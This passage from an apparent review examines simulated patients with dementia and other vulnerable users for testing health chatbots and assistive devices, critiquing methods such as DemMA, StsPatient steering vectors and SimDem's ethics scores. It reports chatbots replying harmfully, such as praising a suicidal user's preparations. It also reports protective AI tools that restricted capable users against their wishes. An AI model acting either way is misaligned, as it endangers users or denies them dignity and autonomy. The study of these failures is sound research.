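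Dementia experts gave DemMA and three simpler versions scores out of 5 for how faithfully they simulated patients. A model with no information about dementia averaged 1.8. Adding a clinical description to the prompt raised this only to 2.2. Fine-tuning on the patients' words raised it to 3.1, and the full DemMA training, which included plans and gestures, raised it to 3.7. For consistency of personality, the version prompted with a clinical description scored 2.5 and DemMA scored 4.0. These results support using fine-tuning to reduce drift, but only in short conversations, since no training dialogue has more than eight turns.

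The three language models that also acted as judges scored DemMA higher than the experts did, at between 4.15 and 4.29 for the same qualities. The experts also thought gestures fitted the words better in the version trained on words alone (4.0) than in DemMA (3.5), even though only DemMA had learned from labelled gestures.

In another test, medical students studied 180 DemMA dialogues and then tried to name the type of dementia in 45 more. They were right about 75% of the time, compared with 81% for experts and 11% for random guessing. The nine types are clearly distinct in DemMA's output, but because the students trained only on DemMA dialogues, the result does not show that they would recognise the same conditions in real patients.

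Song and colleagues argue that a simulator should reproduce the specific patterns of each disease, not just add random variation. They are right, but a safety test also needs random variation within each simulated person.

Fine-tuning can also use recordings of real people. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (2024) describes how Hong and colleagues made "digital twins", models that imitate the speech of particular people, from conversations in the I-CONECT clinical trial. Trained interviewers in the trial held regular video conversations with socially isolated people aged 75 and over, some with normal cognition and some with mild cognitive impairment. *ChatWise* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used nine of these twins to test a companion chatbot. All nine are versions of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, and some show signs of mild cognitive impairment.

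ChatWise first chooses a conversational strategy, such as asking an open question or acknowledging what the user has said, and then writes a reply to match. Each twin had 20 conversations of 20 turns with ChatWise, and another 20 conversations with a chatbot that had no separate strategy step. The twins produced 0.74 tokens for every token from the ordinary chatbot, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for every token from ChatWise, depending on which model chose the strategies. Yang and colleagues interpret the higher ratio as greater engagement, but the ratio also rises when the chatbot says less, and conversations with ChatWise tended to get shorter in later turns.

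They also asked GPT-4o to judge in which of two conversations the twin listened better, spoke more fluently or made more sense. They tested these three criteria with three different models choosing ChatWise's strategies, which gave nine results. ChatWise won less than half of the comparisons in seven of the nine. This does not support the paper's claim that the chatbot improves cognition, and a twin could hardly provide such evidence anyway. The twin's fluency may vary with the conversation, but it has no memory or attention that could get better or worse over months of use.

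The twins' great advantage is that their way of speaking comes from real older people. But those people were talking to a friendly professional about everyday life, and they might write differently to a chatbot about a missed dose. The trial also did not include people with dementia. The need for long recordings narrows the group further. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) built newer twins from the same trial, using the five participants with the most sessions out of about 70. People who keep up regular conversations for months are probably more sociable and better organised than many who would use a companion chatbot.

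### Steering the model from inside

*Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) presented StsPatient, which uses steering vectors to produce the impairment without relying on a prompt or retraining the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and repeatedly transforms that list before choosing the next token. A steering vector is a second list of numbers that can push the model's output in a chosen direction when added to the hidden state.

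To find a vector for memory loss, Zhang and colleagues needed examples that differed in memory and as little else as possible, so they had GPT-5 write 1,000 contrasting pairs of answers. In one pair, a retired teacher with a healthy memory says what he had for breakfast, while the same teacher with memory loss is unsure whether he had the toast yesterday. Each pair of answers also had a matching pair of instructions, one telling the model to act as a patient with memory loss and the other as a healthy person. They did the same for attention, processing speed, reasoning and social cognition (the ability to read other people and social situations).

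They fed both halves of each pair to Qwen3-8B, subtracted the healthy hidden state from the impaired one, and averaged the differences. The patient's age, background and situation are the same in both halves, so they should largely cancel out and leave the direction that separates impaired from healthy text. The program then scales this average vector to a fixed strength, the smallest at which the deficit shows and the sentences are still coherent. A vector that is too weak has no visible effect, and one that is too strong makes the model produce gibberish.

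Earlier methods made the impairment more severe by making the vector stronger, but the output responded erratically. StsPatient keeps the strength fixed and changes how often the vector applies. For each token t, the program draws a random gate z_t, which is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise:

z_t ~ Bernoulli(s)

h′ = h + z_t v

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the steering vector and h′ is the altered state. The vector affects no tokens when s is 0, about three in ten when s is 0.3, and all of them when s is 1.

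The simulated patient's answers when asked whether they have been using a pill organiser show the effect most clearly. When s is 0.3 or below, the patient says yes. At 0.5, the patient says they may have missed a few days. At 0.8, they are unsure where the pills go, and at 0.9 they answer only in fragments.

These random draws don't provide the variation between conversations that a safety test needs. In a reply of 40 tokens with s at 0.3, the vector will affect 12 tokens on average, give or take about three. Over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the share of tokens affected will nearly always be between 27% and 33%. Two conversations with the same s therefore receive almost the same amount of steering, although the words will differ. To simulate good and bad days, a tester would have to vary s from day to day around each person's typical value.

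To test StsPatient, Zhang and colleagues took 100 outpatient cases from a public collection of sample medical reports and removed the diagnoses. They created five impaired versions of each person, one for each deficit, and one healthy version. This produced 500 impaired patients. GPT-5 played a therapist and interviewed every patient for ten turns, with two turns on each kind of ability. Five graduate students also conducted a smaller set of interviews. A language model and the same five students then read transcripts and named zero to two deficits in each. No student rated their own interviews.

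| Simulated patient | Intended deficit named | Another deficit named | Authenticity (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 68% | 42% | 3.32 |
| GPT-5 with a detailed psychological profile | 60% | 48% | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-8B with a simple prompt | 56% | 56% | 3.18 |
| Qwen3-8B with an ordinary steering vector | 64% | 40% | 3.73 |
| StsPatient (Qwen3-8B) | 84% | 32% | 3.96 |

These figures are the students' ratings of the interviews that GPT-5 conducted. StsPatient made the intended deficit much easier to identify, although a rater who picked two of the five deficits at random would be right 40% of the time. Its advantage in realism was small. When the students conducted the interviews, StsPatient scored 3.94 for authenticity and GPT-5 with the psychological profile scored 3.91.

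StsPatient did best at controlling severity. Raters tried to put three conversations at a time in order from mild to severe. The students got the whole order right 92% of the time and the language model 94%, compared with 17% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues had left gaps between the three ranges of s to make them easier to tell apart. In a separate test without those gaps, raters still found the conversations easier to rank as the differences in s grew.

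The most important limitation is that a language model, GPT-5, wrote the contrasting dialogues. The resulting vector captures the difference between GPT-5's portrayals of a person with memory loss and a healthy person, and real patients may differ from healthy people in other ways. Zhang and colleagues needed invented pairs because subtracting one hidden state from another works only if both come from the same person in the same situation, and no recording contains both a patient's answer and the answer that he or she would have given when healthy. Comparing a patient with a different, healthy person would mix the effects of impairment with differences in topic and vocabulary.

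The realism scores are weaker evidence that the invented dialogues are clinically sound than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because the rules for writing the dialogues came from a medical review that the student raters also had to study. The students could confirm that the simulated patients fit the review's description, but they had no way to check that description against real people. The review is also about cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, not dementia. Its five domains do not include orientation, so StsPatient has no separate setting for a person who does not know where he is.

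The other main limitation is that s, the probability of altering a token, does not map linearly to the Mini-Mental State Examination or any other clinical scale, so an s of 0.5 does not mean moderate dementia. The same value can also affect different abilities differently. For example, hesitant speech may appear at a low s, while poor reasoning may need a higher one. In three of the five published sets of sample answers, the replies at s values of 0 and 0.1 are identical. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinicians could decide which range of s counts as mild for each ability. Until someone does this, a tester can make one simulated user more impaired than another but cannot make a simulated population match the mix of severity in a real nursing home.

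### Different purposes and the evidence behind them

The five projects differ in how much they draw on real people and in what their makers wanted from them.

| Project | Basis in real people | Who judged realism | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-activities simulator (Gangaraju and colleagues) | Published descriptions of the stages of Alzheimer's disease | 14 people, half with a role in dementia care | Groundwork for caregiver training and for developing assistive AI and robots |
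| Robot-caregiver simulation (Yuan and colleagues) | Qualitative observations from earlier studies | The researchers themselves | Developing a robot's strategy for giving help |
| DemMA (Song and colleagues) | Clinical literature and experts' checks of invented dialogues | Dementia experts, medical students and language models | Caregiver training and research |
| Twins used for ChatWise (Yang and colleagues) | Recorded conversations from a clinical trial | No realism ratings in the chatbot test | Developing a companion chatbot |
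| StsPatient (Zhang and colleagues) | Sample medical reports for background details, and clinical literature | Five graduate students | Training clinical staff |

None of the five was built to test safety, although other teams have used simulated users to look for risks in chatbots. A simulated patient that is good for training can be poor for a safety test. The form that students used to rate StsPatient gives higher scores for signs of impairment that a trainee can notice. With a chatbot, the user at greatest risk may be someone who writes a clear question, receives a correct answer and then takes the tablets twice. A simulator designed to make impairment recognisable is likely to leave that person out.

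These simulators also lack a record of what has happened to the person. When StsPatient says that it has been using the pill organiser, there is no organiser and no count of the tablets in it, so a tester cannot know whether the answer is true, a lapse of memory or a polite evasion. The missing record affects other answers too. When asked to rate back pain from zero to ten, a simulated patient with an attention deficit said six or seven when s was 0, three or four at 0.4, and eight or nine at 0.5. A chatbot advising on painkillers would be responding to a different complaint each time, although the tester meant to change only the patient's attention.

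Francillette and colleagues built a virtual apartment in which the program records where the detergent is, even when the simulated person has forgotten. Yuan and colleagues show how to connect a separate model of a person's condition to a language model that supplies the words. A safety test of a medical chatbot could combine the two ideas. One part of the program would track the tablets taken, the pain and what the simulated person believes about both, and the language model would turn those beliefs into messages. The tester could then see when a belief is wrong, whether the chatbot corrects it, and whether the simulated person takes another tablet anyway.

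## Deciding what counts as harm and scoring it

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a simulated woman to take one tablet, and she takes two. A program that tracks her tablets and beliefs will record all of this, but it cannot record a harm unless someone has written a rule for what counts as one. The rule might count every extra tablet, only a toxic dose, or only a toxic dose that a better reply would have prevented. Her extra tablet could count as a harm under the first rule but not under the others.

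A simulated nursing home called SimDem is the clearest worked example of this problem, partly because the researchers who used it published a scoring rule that failed and explained how they noticed the failure.

### SimDem's residents, watches and nurses

*SimDem* (Shaukat, Hiller and colleagues, 2021) turns the floor plan of an existing nursing home into a grid of cells 50 centimetres across. Each simulated resident has a schedule of meals and appointments and has to walk to them.

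Whether a resident gets lost depends on his memory of the building. As he walks, the program adds the cells he can see to that memory. Once the memory reaches its fixed capacity, the oldest cells drop out. While it contains his destination, he is oriented and takes the shortest route. If the destination drops out, he is disoriented and wanders into the nearest cells he does not remember. In the published experiments, seeing a landmark, such as a picture on the wall, had a 10% chance of bringing the destination back.

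The smartwatch has a 10% chance at each time step of detecting that its wearer is disoriented. It then gives a direction, which works 80% of the time. After a failed prompt it waits a minute before trying again, and after three failures in a row it calls the nearest available nurse. Nurses also go to help without being called if a disoriented resident comes within sight. They always recognise disorientation, and residents always follow them.

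For residents with only a tenth of the full memory capacity, the results were as follows.

| Help available | Episodes of disorientation | Average length of an episode (time units) | Time disoriented without a nurse | Time guided by a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 81 | 42% | 0% |
| Nurses | 22 | 21 | 10% | 13% |
| Nurses and watch | 29 | 8 | 5% | 10% |

Measured by time, the watch is a clear improvement, since it halves the share of the day that residents spend lost and alone. Measured by the number of episodes, it does worse than nurses without a watch, and worse even than no help. The likely reason is that a nurse takes the resident all the way to his appointment, while a prompt only puts the destination back into a very small memory, from which it soon drops out again. (Shaukat and colleagues do not report how many runs the figures come from, so a difference of a few episodes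 may be chance.)

The better measure depends on the harm the tester has in mind. The danger of reaching a staircase or an unlocked door grows with time spent wandering, so time is the better measure of that risk. The number of episodes matters more if the worst part is the moment when the person realises they are lost.

### From a record to a score

Schicktanz and colleagues named the scoring step "ethical compliance quantification". A tester runs the simulation many times and then applies a set of formulas (the "value model") to the record of each run. Each formula produces a number for one value, such as safety.

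They introduce the idea with the floor plan of a new care home. Efficiency could be the straight-line distance between two places divided by the distance a person actually walks. Fairness could be one person's efficiency divided by another's, with 1 as the ideal. But a frail resident may suffer more from a detour than a fit one, so someone could reasonably demand that the formula account for fitness. Writing the formula down exposes that disagreement, which a general commitment to fairness would have hidden.

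The tester can then change the watch's rules alone, which may lead to a better watch, or the formulas alone, which tests whether the scores make sense. Schicktanz and colleagues were mainly interested in the formulas, and they state that they do not claim to predict how a real watch would affect real residents.

This modesty is appropriate given the data behind the model. According to a footnote in the preprint by Schicktanz and colleagues, the probability of a wrong turn comes from a wayfinding study of eight people with light to medium dementia. Their average score on the Mini-Mental State Examination was 22.5, which would have counted as mild in the COACH trial. Many nursing home residents are more impaired.

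### A safety score that ranked the policies backwards

The design question was how many failed prompts the watch should allow before it calls a nurse. Over 1,809 runs, Schicktanz and colleagues compared policies ranging from calling as soon as the watch detects disorientation to calling only after five prompts fail. They also simulated nurses without the watch, and residents with no help.

The original safety score counted all the time a resident spent disoriented as unsafe, so calling a nurse immediately scored as less safe than waiting until five prompts had failed.

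An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A resident loses her way. Under the first policy, the watch calls a nurse, who arrives after two minutes and walks with her for six minutes to the dining room. She doesn't know where she is until they get there, so she is disoriented for eight minutes. Under the second policy, the watch gives a prompt every minute, and the fourth one works. She is disoriented for four minutes, all of them alone. The second policy does better on the original score because that score counts the six minutes with the nurse as danger.

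Schicktanz and colleagues therefore changed the formula to count only the time a resident was disoriented without a nurse. In the example, calling a nurse immediately now results in two unsafe minutes, and prompting results in four. The ranking also reversed in the full set of runs, with an immediate call becoming the safer policy. Using nurses but no watch was the least safe option apart from no help, because nurses had to come across lost residents themselves.

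More runs could not have revealed this mistake. The 2021 version of SimDem already had a separate state for residents walking with a nurse, but the formula did not account for that distinction.

Schicktanz and colleagues noticed the problem because the result contradicted the common-sense view that a lost person is safer with a nurse than without one. Checking results against common sense would not have caught an equally bad formula that happened to give the expected ranking, and it helps little with questions that have no obvious answer. Testers also risk adjusting formulas until the results confirm what they already believed. This correction is sound because a nurse can stop someone from walking into danger, which would be true whatever ranking the formula had given.

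The refined score weights every unaccompanied minute equally, so it does not single out the long episodes that are most dangerous. A tester could count those from the same records, without running the simulation again. The score also counts time with a nurse as always safe, even if the nurse is hurrying a frightened resident who does not want to go.

### The cost in nurses' time

Calling a nurse immediately takes time the nurse could have spent on something else. Schicktanz and colleagues measured this with a score they called fairness, the share of nurses' time left for care other than guiding lost residents. Waiting longer before calling a nurse improved this score but worsened safety. The watch also added to the nurses' workload, because they heard about residents they would otherwise never have noticed.

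The trade-off is believable, but "fairness" is an odd label. In the floor-plan example, fairness meant comparing what different people received. The nursing-home score makes no such comparison, so it would be the same whether two residents shared the nurses' attention equally or one got all of it.

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on two numbers, the watch's chance of detecting disorientation and the chance that a prompt will work. Schicktanz and colleagues describe both as design parameters, meaning that the tester sets them. Shaukat and colleagues used an 80% chance of success per prompt in their 2021 experiments. In a 2023 paper on the same simulator, the figure was 20%. If prompts succeed or fail independently and nothing else helps the resident, the chance that five in a row fail is

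0.80^5 = 33% when each prompt has a 20% chance of working

0.20^5 = 0.03% when each prompt has an 80% chance of working

A third of the episodes the watch detects would still end in a call to a nurse with the less effective prompts, after the resident had walked alone while five prompts failed, compared with almost none with the more effective prompts. A nursing home choosing between the two policies would need to know which figure is closer to the truth, and it cannot learn that from the simulation.

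Other assumptions favour the watch more directly. It prompts only people who are disoriented, so residents never get the kind of mistaken prompt that COACH gave. SimDem's prompts cannot frighten anyone, and its nurses have no other work to leave unfinished. Schicktanz and colleagues report that the watch always increased safety in their simulation, but these assumptions made that result almost inevitable. They add that the example is of limited use for designing an actual watch, and that choosing the best policy would require a more realistic simulation.

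### Autonomy, justice and beneficence as percentages

Shaukat, Põder and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System*, applied the method to established principles of medical ethics and proposed it as a new tool for health technology assessment. They began with the four principles of the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. They then wrote formulas for three of them:

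Autonomy = (1 − time guided by a nurse / total time) × 100

Justice, measured as nurse efficiency = (time the nurse is inactive / total time) × 100

Beneficence, measured as travel efficiency = (normal travel time / actual travel time) × 100

The simulation had three nurses and five residents with six appointments each. Shaukat and colleagues varied the probability of disorientation from 0 to 1 and the number of failed prompts before a call from none to five. As the watch waited longer, residents scored higher for autonomy and nurses for efficiency, while travel efficiency hardly changed. On these three measures, waiting for five failed prompts looks like the best policy.

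They left out the principle that forbids harm. Schicktanz and colleagues included a safety score in their own analysis with SimDem, and there a longer wait clearly reduced safety. A tester can therefore hide a conflict between values, without intending to, by not scoring one of them.

The formulas for autonomy and efficiency have a more basic weakness, which we can see by applying them to the invented resident from earlier. The table covers one hour and adds a third case, in which she is lost for half an hour and nobody comes.

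| What happens | Disoriented | Disoriented without a nurse | Autonomy | Nurse efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch calls a nurse at once | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 90% | 87% |
| Fourth prompt works | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| Nobody helps | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Neglect gets full marks for both autonomy and efficiency. In the simulation, nurses were similarly inactive most of the time when residents had no watch, because they did not know that anyone was lost. Travel efficiency partly corrects for this, since a resident who wanders for half an hour arrives late. Shaukat and colleagues call their definitions "over simplified" and say that they wanted to demonstrate a method, not to define autonomy. That is fair, but people can easily quote a percentage labelled "autonomy" without the formula.

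A better formula would have to account for differences in what people object to. In interviews, Schicktanz and colleagues found some people with dementia who would accept directions from a device but did not want it to alert anyone else or limit where they could go. Others would accept tracking and alarms because these would relieve their carers. The same call to a nurse would therefore go against the first group's wishes but be in line with the second's.

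Value preference profiles are one attempt to build this difference into the scores. *Value preference profiles and ethical compliance quantification* (2024) derives several typical profiles from interviews with 27 people with dementia and family carers and uses them in a simulation. In the example, suppose one resident dislikes a call to the nurse as much as five minutes of being lost, and another does not mind it. For the first resident, the immediate call counts as seven minutes of harm (two alone plus five for the call), and the prompts count as four. For the second, the call counts as two and the prompts still count as four. The prompts are therefore better for the first resident and the immediate call is better for the second, even though the events are the same.

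Many values are never turned into a formula. *Ethical and Social Issues in Co-Intelligent Monitoring and Assistive Technologies*, the final report of the German project behind SimDem, describes interviews with ten people with dementia, ten relatives and ten professionals. Schicktanz, Kirste and colleagues identified 44 values in the interviews and grouped them into 18. Care and empathy had the most connections to the others. The scores described here measure neither, and probably could not, because SimDem records where people are and whether they are lost. The report also describes a conflict between the safety that relatives want and the autonomy that people with dementia want, so choosing the weights in a combined score means taking a side.

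### Quality-adjusted life years and the choice of rater

Health technology assessment has long used a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), for outcomes as different as a broken hip and a year of anxiety. The number of QALYs is the number of years lived multiplied by a weight for their quality. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for a state that people consider as bad as being dead, and a few states score below 0. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 equal six QALYs.

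Analysts usually obtain the weights from a short questionnaire. The EQ-5D, one of the most common, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Analysts convert the answers into a weight using values from surveys of the general public.

With QALYs, a tester can add up harms of different severity, which SimDem's safety score cannot do. Suppose a resident has five years to live at a quality-of-life weight of 0.6. If she dies after a fall, she loses three QALYs. If she breaks her hip instead and her weight drops to 0.4 for a year, she loses 0.2. A tester could attach these losses to events in a simulation and compare a watch that prevents a few falls with one that prevents many minor injuries.

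Short-lived distress counts for very little in this calculation. If a sudden voice from the watch frightens her and lowers her weight by 0.3 for ten minutes, it would take 525,600 frights to equal the loss from her death. With one fright a day, she would lose about 0.002 QALYs in a year. Some people would accept that ratio, while others would say that a device that frightens a confused person every day is unacceptable, even if it occasionally saves a life. The EQ-5D also has no question about whether people have a say in their own lives. If an assistant takes a decision away from someone, the loss counts only if it makes the person anxious or interferes with one of the other listed areas.

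Dementia adds the problem of who should fill in the questionnaire. People with dementia tend to rate their own quality of life higher than their carers rate it. They may have adapted to their condition and value what they can still do, they may be unaware of some of their difficulties, or both. Carers may see problems that the person does not report, but they also tend to give lower ratings when they are exhausted or depressed.

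The gap can change the result of an assessment. If the resident rates her life at 0.8 and her daughter rates it at 0.6 (again, invented figures), preventing a death that would come five years early is worth four QALYs by the resident's rating and three by the daughter's. But a device that restored full quality of life would gain 0.2 QALYs a year by the resident's rating and 0.4 by the daughter's. Using the daughter's ratings therefore makes life-saving restrictions look less valuable and improvements in daily life look more valuable. Many people would probably guess the opposite, since relatives often ask for more safety.

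A carer's answers can also depend on the instructions. A daughter can be asked how she rates her mother's health or how she thinks her mother would rate it, and the EQ-5D has a separate proxy version for each. Neither measures the mother's experience directly, although with severe dementia there may be no alternative.

A simulated user has no quality of life to report, so the tester has to supply the weights for scoring harm. If those weights come from carers, every simulated person will reflect the carers' view, and the tester can't detect this by running the simulation more often.

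### Protection, refusal and the dignity of risk

A low accident rate can also hide the harm of over-protection. "Dignity of risk" is the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks, as other adults do. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*, a position paper that reviewed 33 references on the ethics of assistive technology, lists the right to take risks and over-protection among the recurring issues. Participants in *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies* thought users should be able to refuse a device's help and put autonomy before safety. They also asked who would switch the device off in that case.

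*How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* cites several studies in which people with dementia often refused medication, food or a shower, and notes that they may refuse devices too. SimDem's residents cannot refuse anything, so no formula applied to its records could detect a nurse overriding a refusal. Shaukat and colleagues planned to add refusal, anger and frustration later. Until a simulator includes these reactions, a policy that relies on nurses taking people by the arm will seem less harmful than it is.

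The best evidence on how restrictions feel to users comes from Meng and colleagues' interview study of AI health tools and companion chatbots. It covered 45 people with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). Some of the tools they used were designed to protect them by giving only cautious answers about health, asking a relative to approve certain actions, cutting long conversations short, or answering a question with a series of questions to keep the user thinking.

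Almost all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, found that these protections also got in their way. One man wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person to confirm the change by face recognition. Another had to consult his family about things he felt able to decide, and objected, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman said that tasks she used to manage alone now took many steps and other people's help, and she saw the accessibility features themselves as the barrier.

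Doctors and relatives saw the same protections differently. They valued a chatbot that admitted it was unsure and a system that made someone accountable for each decision. Their caution may be partly justified, because a person who cannot tell a safe suggestion from a dangerous one may be able to use the tool only with a relative's approval. Tests on simulated people should therefore score those with mild and severe impairment separately. An average over both groups could show a modest benefit from a restriction that helps one group a lot and makes the other group's lives worse.

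Some protections may also create new hazards. One man who saw a notice that the system was recording him said he no longer dared to tell it everything. If he held back a symptom or a missed dose, the chatbot's advice could be wrong for him. A test that scored the notice only as a gain in transparency would miss this risk.

Complaints became rare as impairment grew more severe. This may be partly because the protections suited severely impaired people better, but the study has no direct evidence on whether these users resented the restrictions, since none of the 11 people with severe impairment gave an interview. Meng and colleagues learned about them, and about three of the people with moderate impairment, only from 14 doctors and relatives. They used these accounts only for behaviour that a carer could observe, and drew conclusions about feelings only from people who spoke for themselves.

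The carers' accounts suggest several reasons why conflicts became harder to see. Severely impaired people used the tools less often and for simpler purposes, such as checking a reminder. Relatives chose the options and pressed the buttons for them. One carer said that a woman did whatever she was told and didn't seem to mind, which could mean she was content, resigned or unable to object.

Counting complaints is a misleading way to score a simulation, because the more impaired the simulated user is, the fewer complaints there will be and the better the assistant will look. An assistant that discouraged people from objecting would score best. Meng and colleagues recommend measuring participation instead, such as how often users start an interaction, understand an answer or challenge a suggestion. A simulation could record all of these if its simulated users can do them. They also recommend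 asking people about their sense of control, which only a real person can report.

Simulation has one advantage here. A tester can remove a restriction and run the same situation again, which shows what the user lost even if she never complains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mildly impaired user left alone changes her reminder correctly in 98 out of 100 runs, and a severely impaired user does so in 60. Always requiring a relative's approval would prevent two mistakes for the first user and 40 for the second, but it would also take away 98 sound decisions from the first and 60 from the second.

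Whether the rule is justified also depends on how serious the mistakes are. Two mistakes in a hundred might be worth preventing when the reminder is to take insulin, but hardly when it is to water the plants. The dignity of risk also implies that she should be free to make some of those mistakes, so a tester cannot automatically count each one as a harm that the assistant should have stopped.

Researchers could ask people what they would count as harm while they can still explain it, and Meng and colleagues urge researchers to seek out users at the mild stage. Those answers may change later, however. One man with moderate impairment told them that he would once have been angry at such limited information, but that it was now "just right for me". If researchers scored harm by his earlier wishes, they would record a harm he no longer feels, but if they used his present wishes, they would be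 relying on a judgement that, by his own account, his illness has changed.

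## What simulated vulnerable users have revealed about chatbots

The simulated vulnerable users in the main chatbot tests so far struggle with medical vocabulary, have depression or psychosis, or arrive dazed at an emergency department. They do not have dementia. Some tests from 2026 include forgetful or disoriented patients, but none of the studies described below measures harm to simulated people with dementia. The studies still show what a simulated user adds to the usual test, in which a chatbot answers a list of clearly written questions one at a time.

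### The same patient in different words

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews people with depression about their medical history and then recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 medical histories from the health records of a large US research programme. Each history contained about eight facts, such as a diagnosis or a medicine, and GPT-4.1 played the patients.

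Every history appeared in five versions that differed only in how the patient spoke. Three represented limited, functional and proficient health literacy, which is the ability to understand and use medical information. A proficient patient might say that she takes 20 milligrams of fluoxetine a day, while a patient with limited literacy might mention "my morning pill" for her nerves. The other two versions imitated the speech of people with depression or severe health anxiety. The researchers also varied the patient's behavior, making her cooperative, distracted or hostile while keeping her way of speaking the same. Together with some combinations of speech and behavior, these variations produced 500 conversations.

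The chatbot has to match each phrase to a standard medical term and passes only its first choice to the part of the program that recommends a drug. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the patient spoke.

| Patient's way of speaking | Facts matched correctly at first choice |
|---|---|
| Limited health literacy | 47.6% |
| Functional health literacy | 69.6% |
| Proficient health literacy | 81.9% |
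| Depressed | 62.0% |
| Anxious about health | 63.7% |

The recommendations got worse too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.73 for cooperative patients with proficient literacy and 0.48 for those with limited literacy. A test that used only textbook terms would have missed this, and because the medical histories were the same, the gap must come from how the patients talked. (It was not purely a matter of vocabulary, since patients with limited literacy also mentioned about 12% fewer facts.)

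The chatbot's mistake is less clear, but it was probably asking too few follow-up questions. The people who checked the simulated patients accepted "happy pills" as a correct way to say Prozac, but no listener could be sure of the drug from those words. A nurse would ask for the name on the box. Shawon and colleagues include follow-up questions among their suggested remedies. The exact percentages depend on how vague the prompt made the patients, and the researchers have not yet compared these conversations with real ones.

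Limited health literacy differs from cognitive impairment. A man who calls fluoxetine his morning pill still knows which pill he means and whether he has taken it, while a man with memory loss may know the drug's name but not remember taking it. Better matching of everyday words to medical terms would help only the first man.

The distracted patients more closely resemble people with cognitive impairment. They lose track of questions, drift to unrelated topics such as the dog, and are unsure of their answers. Shawon and colleagues compare this to the poor attention that often comes with depression, but they call the comparison illustrative because they did not check the behaviour against real patients.

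The distracted patients also caused a problem for the test, because about 10% of the medical details they gave were not in their histories, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients. A chatbot that writes down a painkiller the patient invented has done nothing wrong. Some invention may be realistic in a person with memory loss, but here too the tester needs a record of what is true.

### Warning signs spread over a conversation

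*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned each case into five stories for each of 24 kinds of user, who differed in age group, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's messages, in which the condition worsens over three to five stages.

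The researchers sent the messages to GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model that people often use for companionship and role-play. The conversations totaled 157,054 turns. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then rated whether each reply after the opening messages made harm more likely, made it less likely or had no real effect.

About 37% of the rated replies made harm more likely. GPT-5 improved the situation in an average of 87% of its replies, compared with 26% for Euryale. All four models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about the newest chatbots, and the kinds of failure are more informative.

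In one scenario, a user in the third stage of a suicidal crisis described sorting out a file cabinet, setting the utility bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords and labelling a folder for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and brave. The praise is alarming only because of the user's earlier messages, since many people put their papers in order for ordinary reasons. A test with single questions would either leave out those earlier messages or ask about suicide openly, and the models were better at recognising open distress. Among replies that were not neutral, the share that helped rose from 52% in the first stage to 65% in the fourth.

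Part of that rise may come from how GPT-5-mini rated the replies. It was given a description of the whole scenario, including the expected outcome, while the chatbot had only the conversation so far. A cheerful reply to a lonely child looks careless to a reader who already knows that the child will become dependent on the chatbot. The paper also stresses that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, but the study was designed so that those stages contain about half of the messages, so the figure is hardly higher than an even spread would produce.

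A bigger limitation is that the simulated user never reacts to the chatbot. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse even after excellent advice. The rater also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. The study therefore shows that chatbots miss signs that build up over many messages. Testing whether one bad reply leads to the next, or whether a better early reply would have prevented the crisis, would require a simulated user who responds to the chatbot.

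Most people with dementia are old, so the results for elderly users are relevant here. The odds of a helpful rather than a harmful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults. If other adults received helpful replies 60% of the time, elderly users would receive them about 53% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than the literacy gap because GPT-5 wrote new stories for each group, so older and younger users' messages differed in more than age. The chatbots may have done worse because of the stories rather than the users' age. The reported confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because the regression's 125,715 replies came from only 2,160 scenarios and replies within a scenario resemble one another. Age, gender and income together accounted for only 3.1% of the explained variation in outcomes, far less than the choice of model and the type and stage of the crisis.

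One of the 18 cases, which the researchers classed as addiction, was that of Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired cook who set out to meet "Big sis Billie". The study's design called for 120 scenarios based on his case, 30 of them with an elderly user. The researchers varied users' age, gender and income but not cognitive impairment, so the results can't show whether a confused user fared worse than a clear-headed one in the same situation.

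### Hazards listed in advance

Reported cases reveal only harms that someone has noticed and written about. Safety engineers usually list what could go wrong before anything does. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) applied this method to chatbots that take a medical history, for example by phoning someone after a cataract operation. Lim works at Ufonia, which develops clinical chatbots, so this is partly a developer's own test.

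In workshops with a clinician and a safety specialist, the team listed 17 things a patient might do, such as going off topic or disputing the chatbot's summary. They then listed 28 ways the chatbot should respond and 40 ways it could fail to. A simulated patient, PatBot, acts out each situation, and a second language model, BehvJudge, reads the conversation and decides whether the hazard occurred. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk on the project, says the judge is automated because engineers cannot read thousands of conversations and lack the clinical knowledge to assess them.

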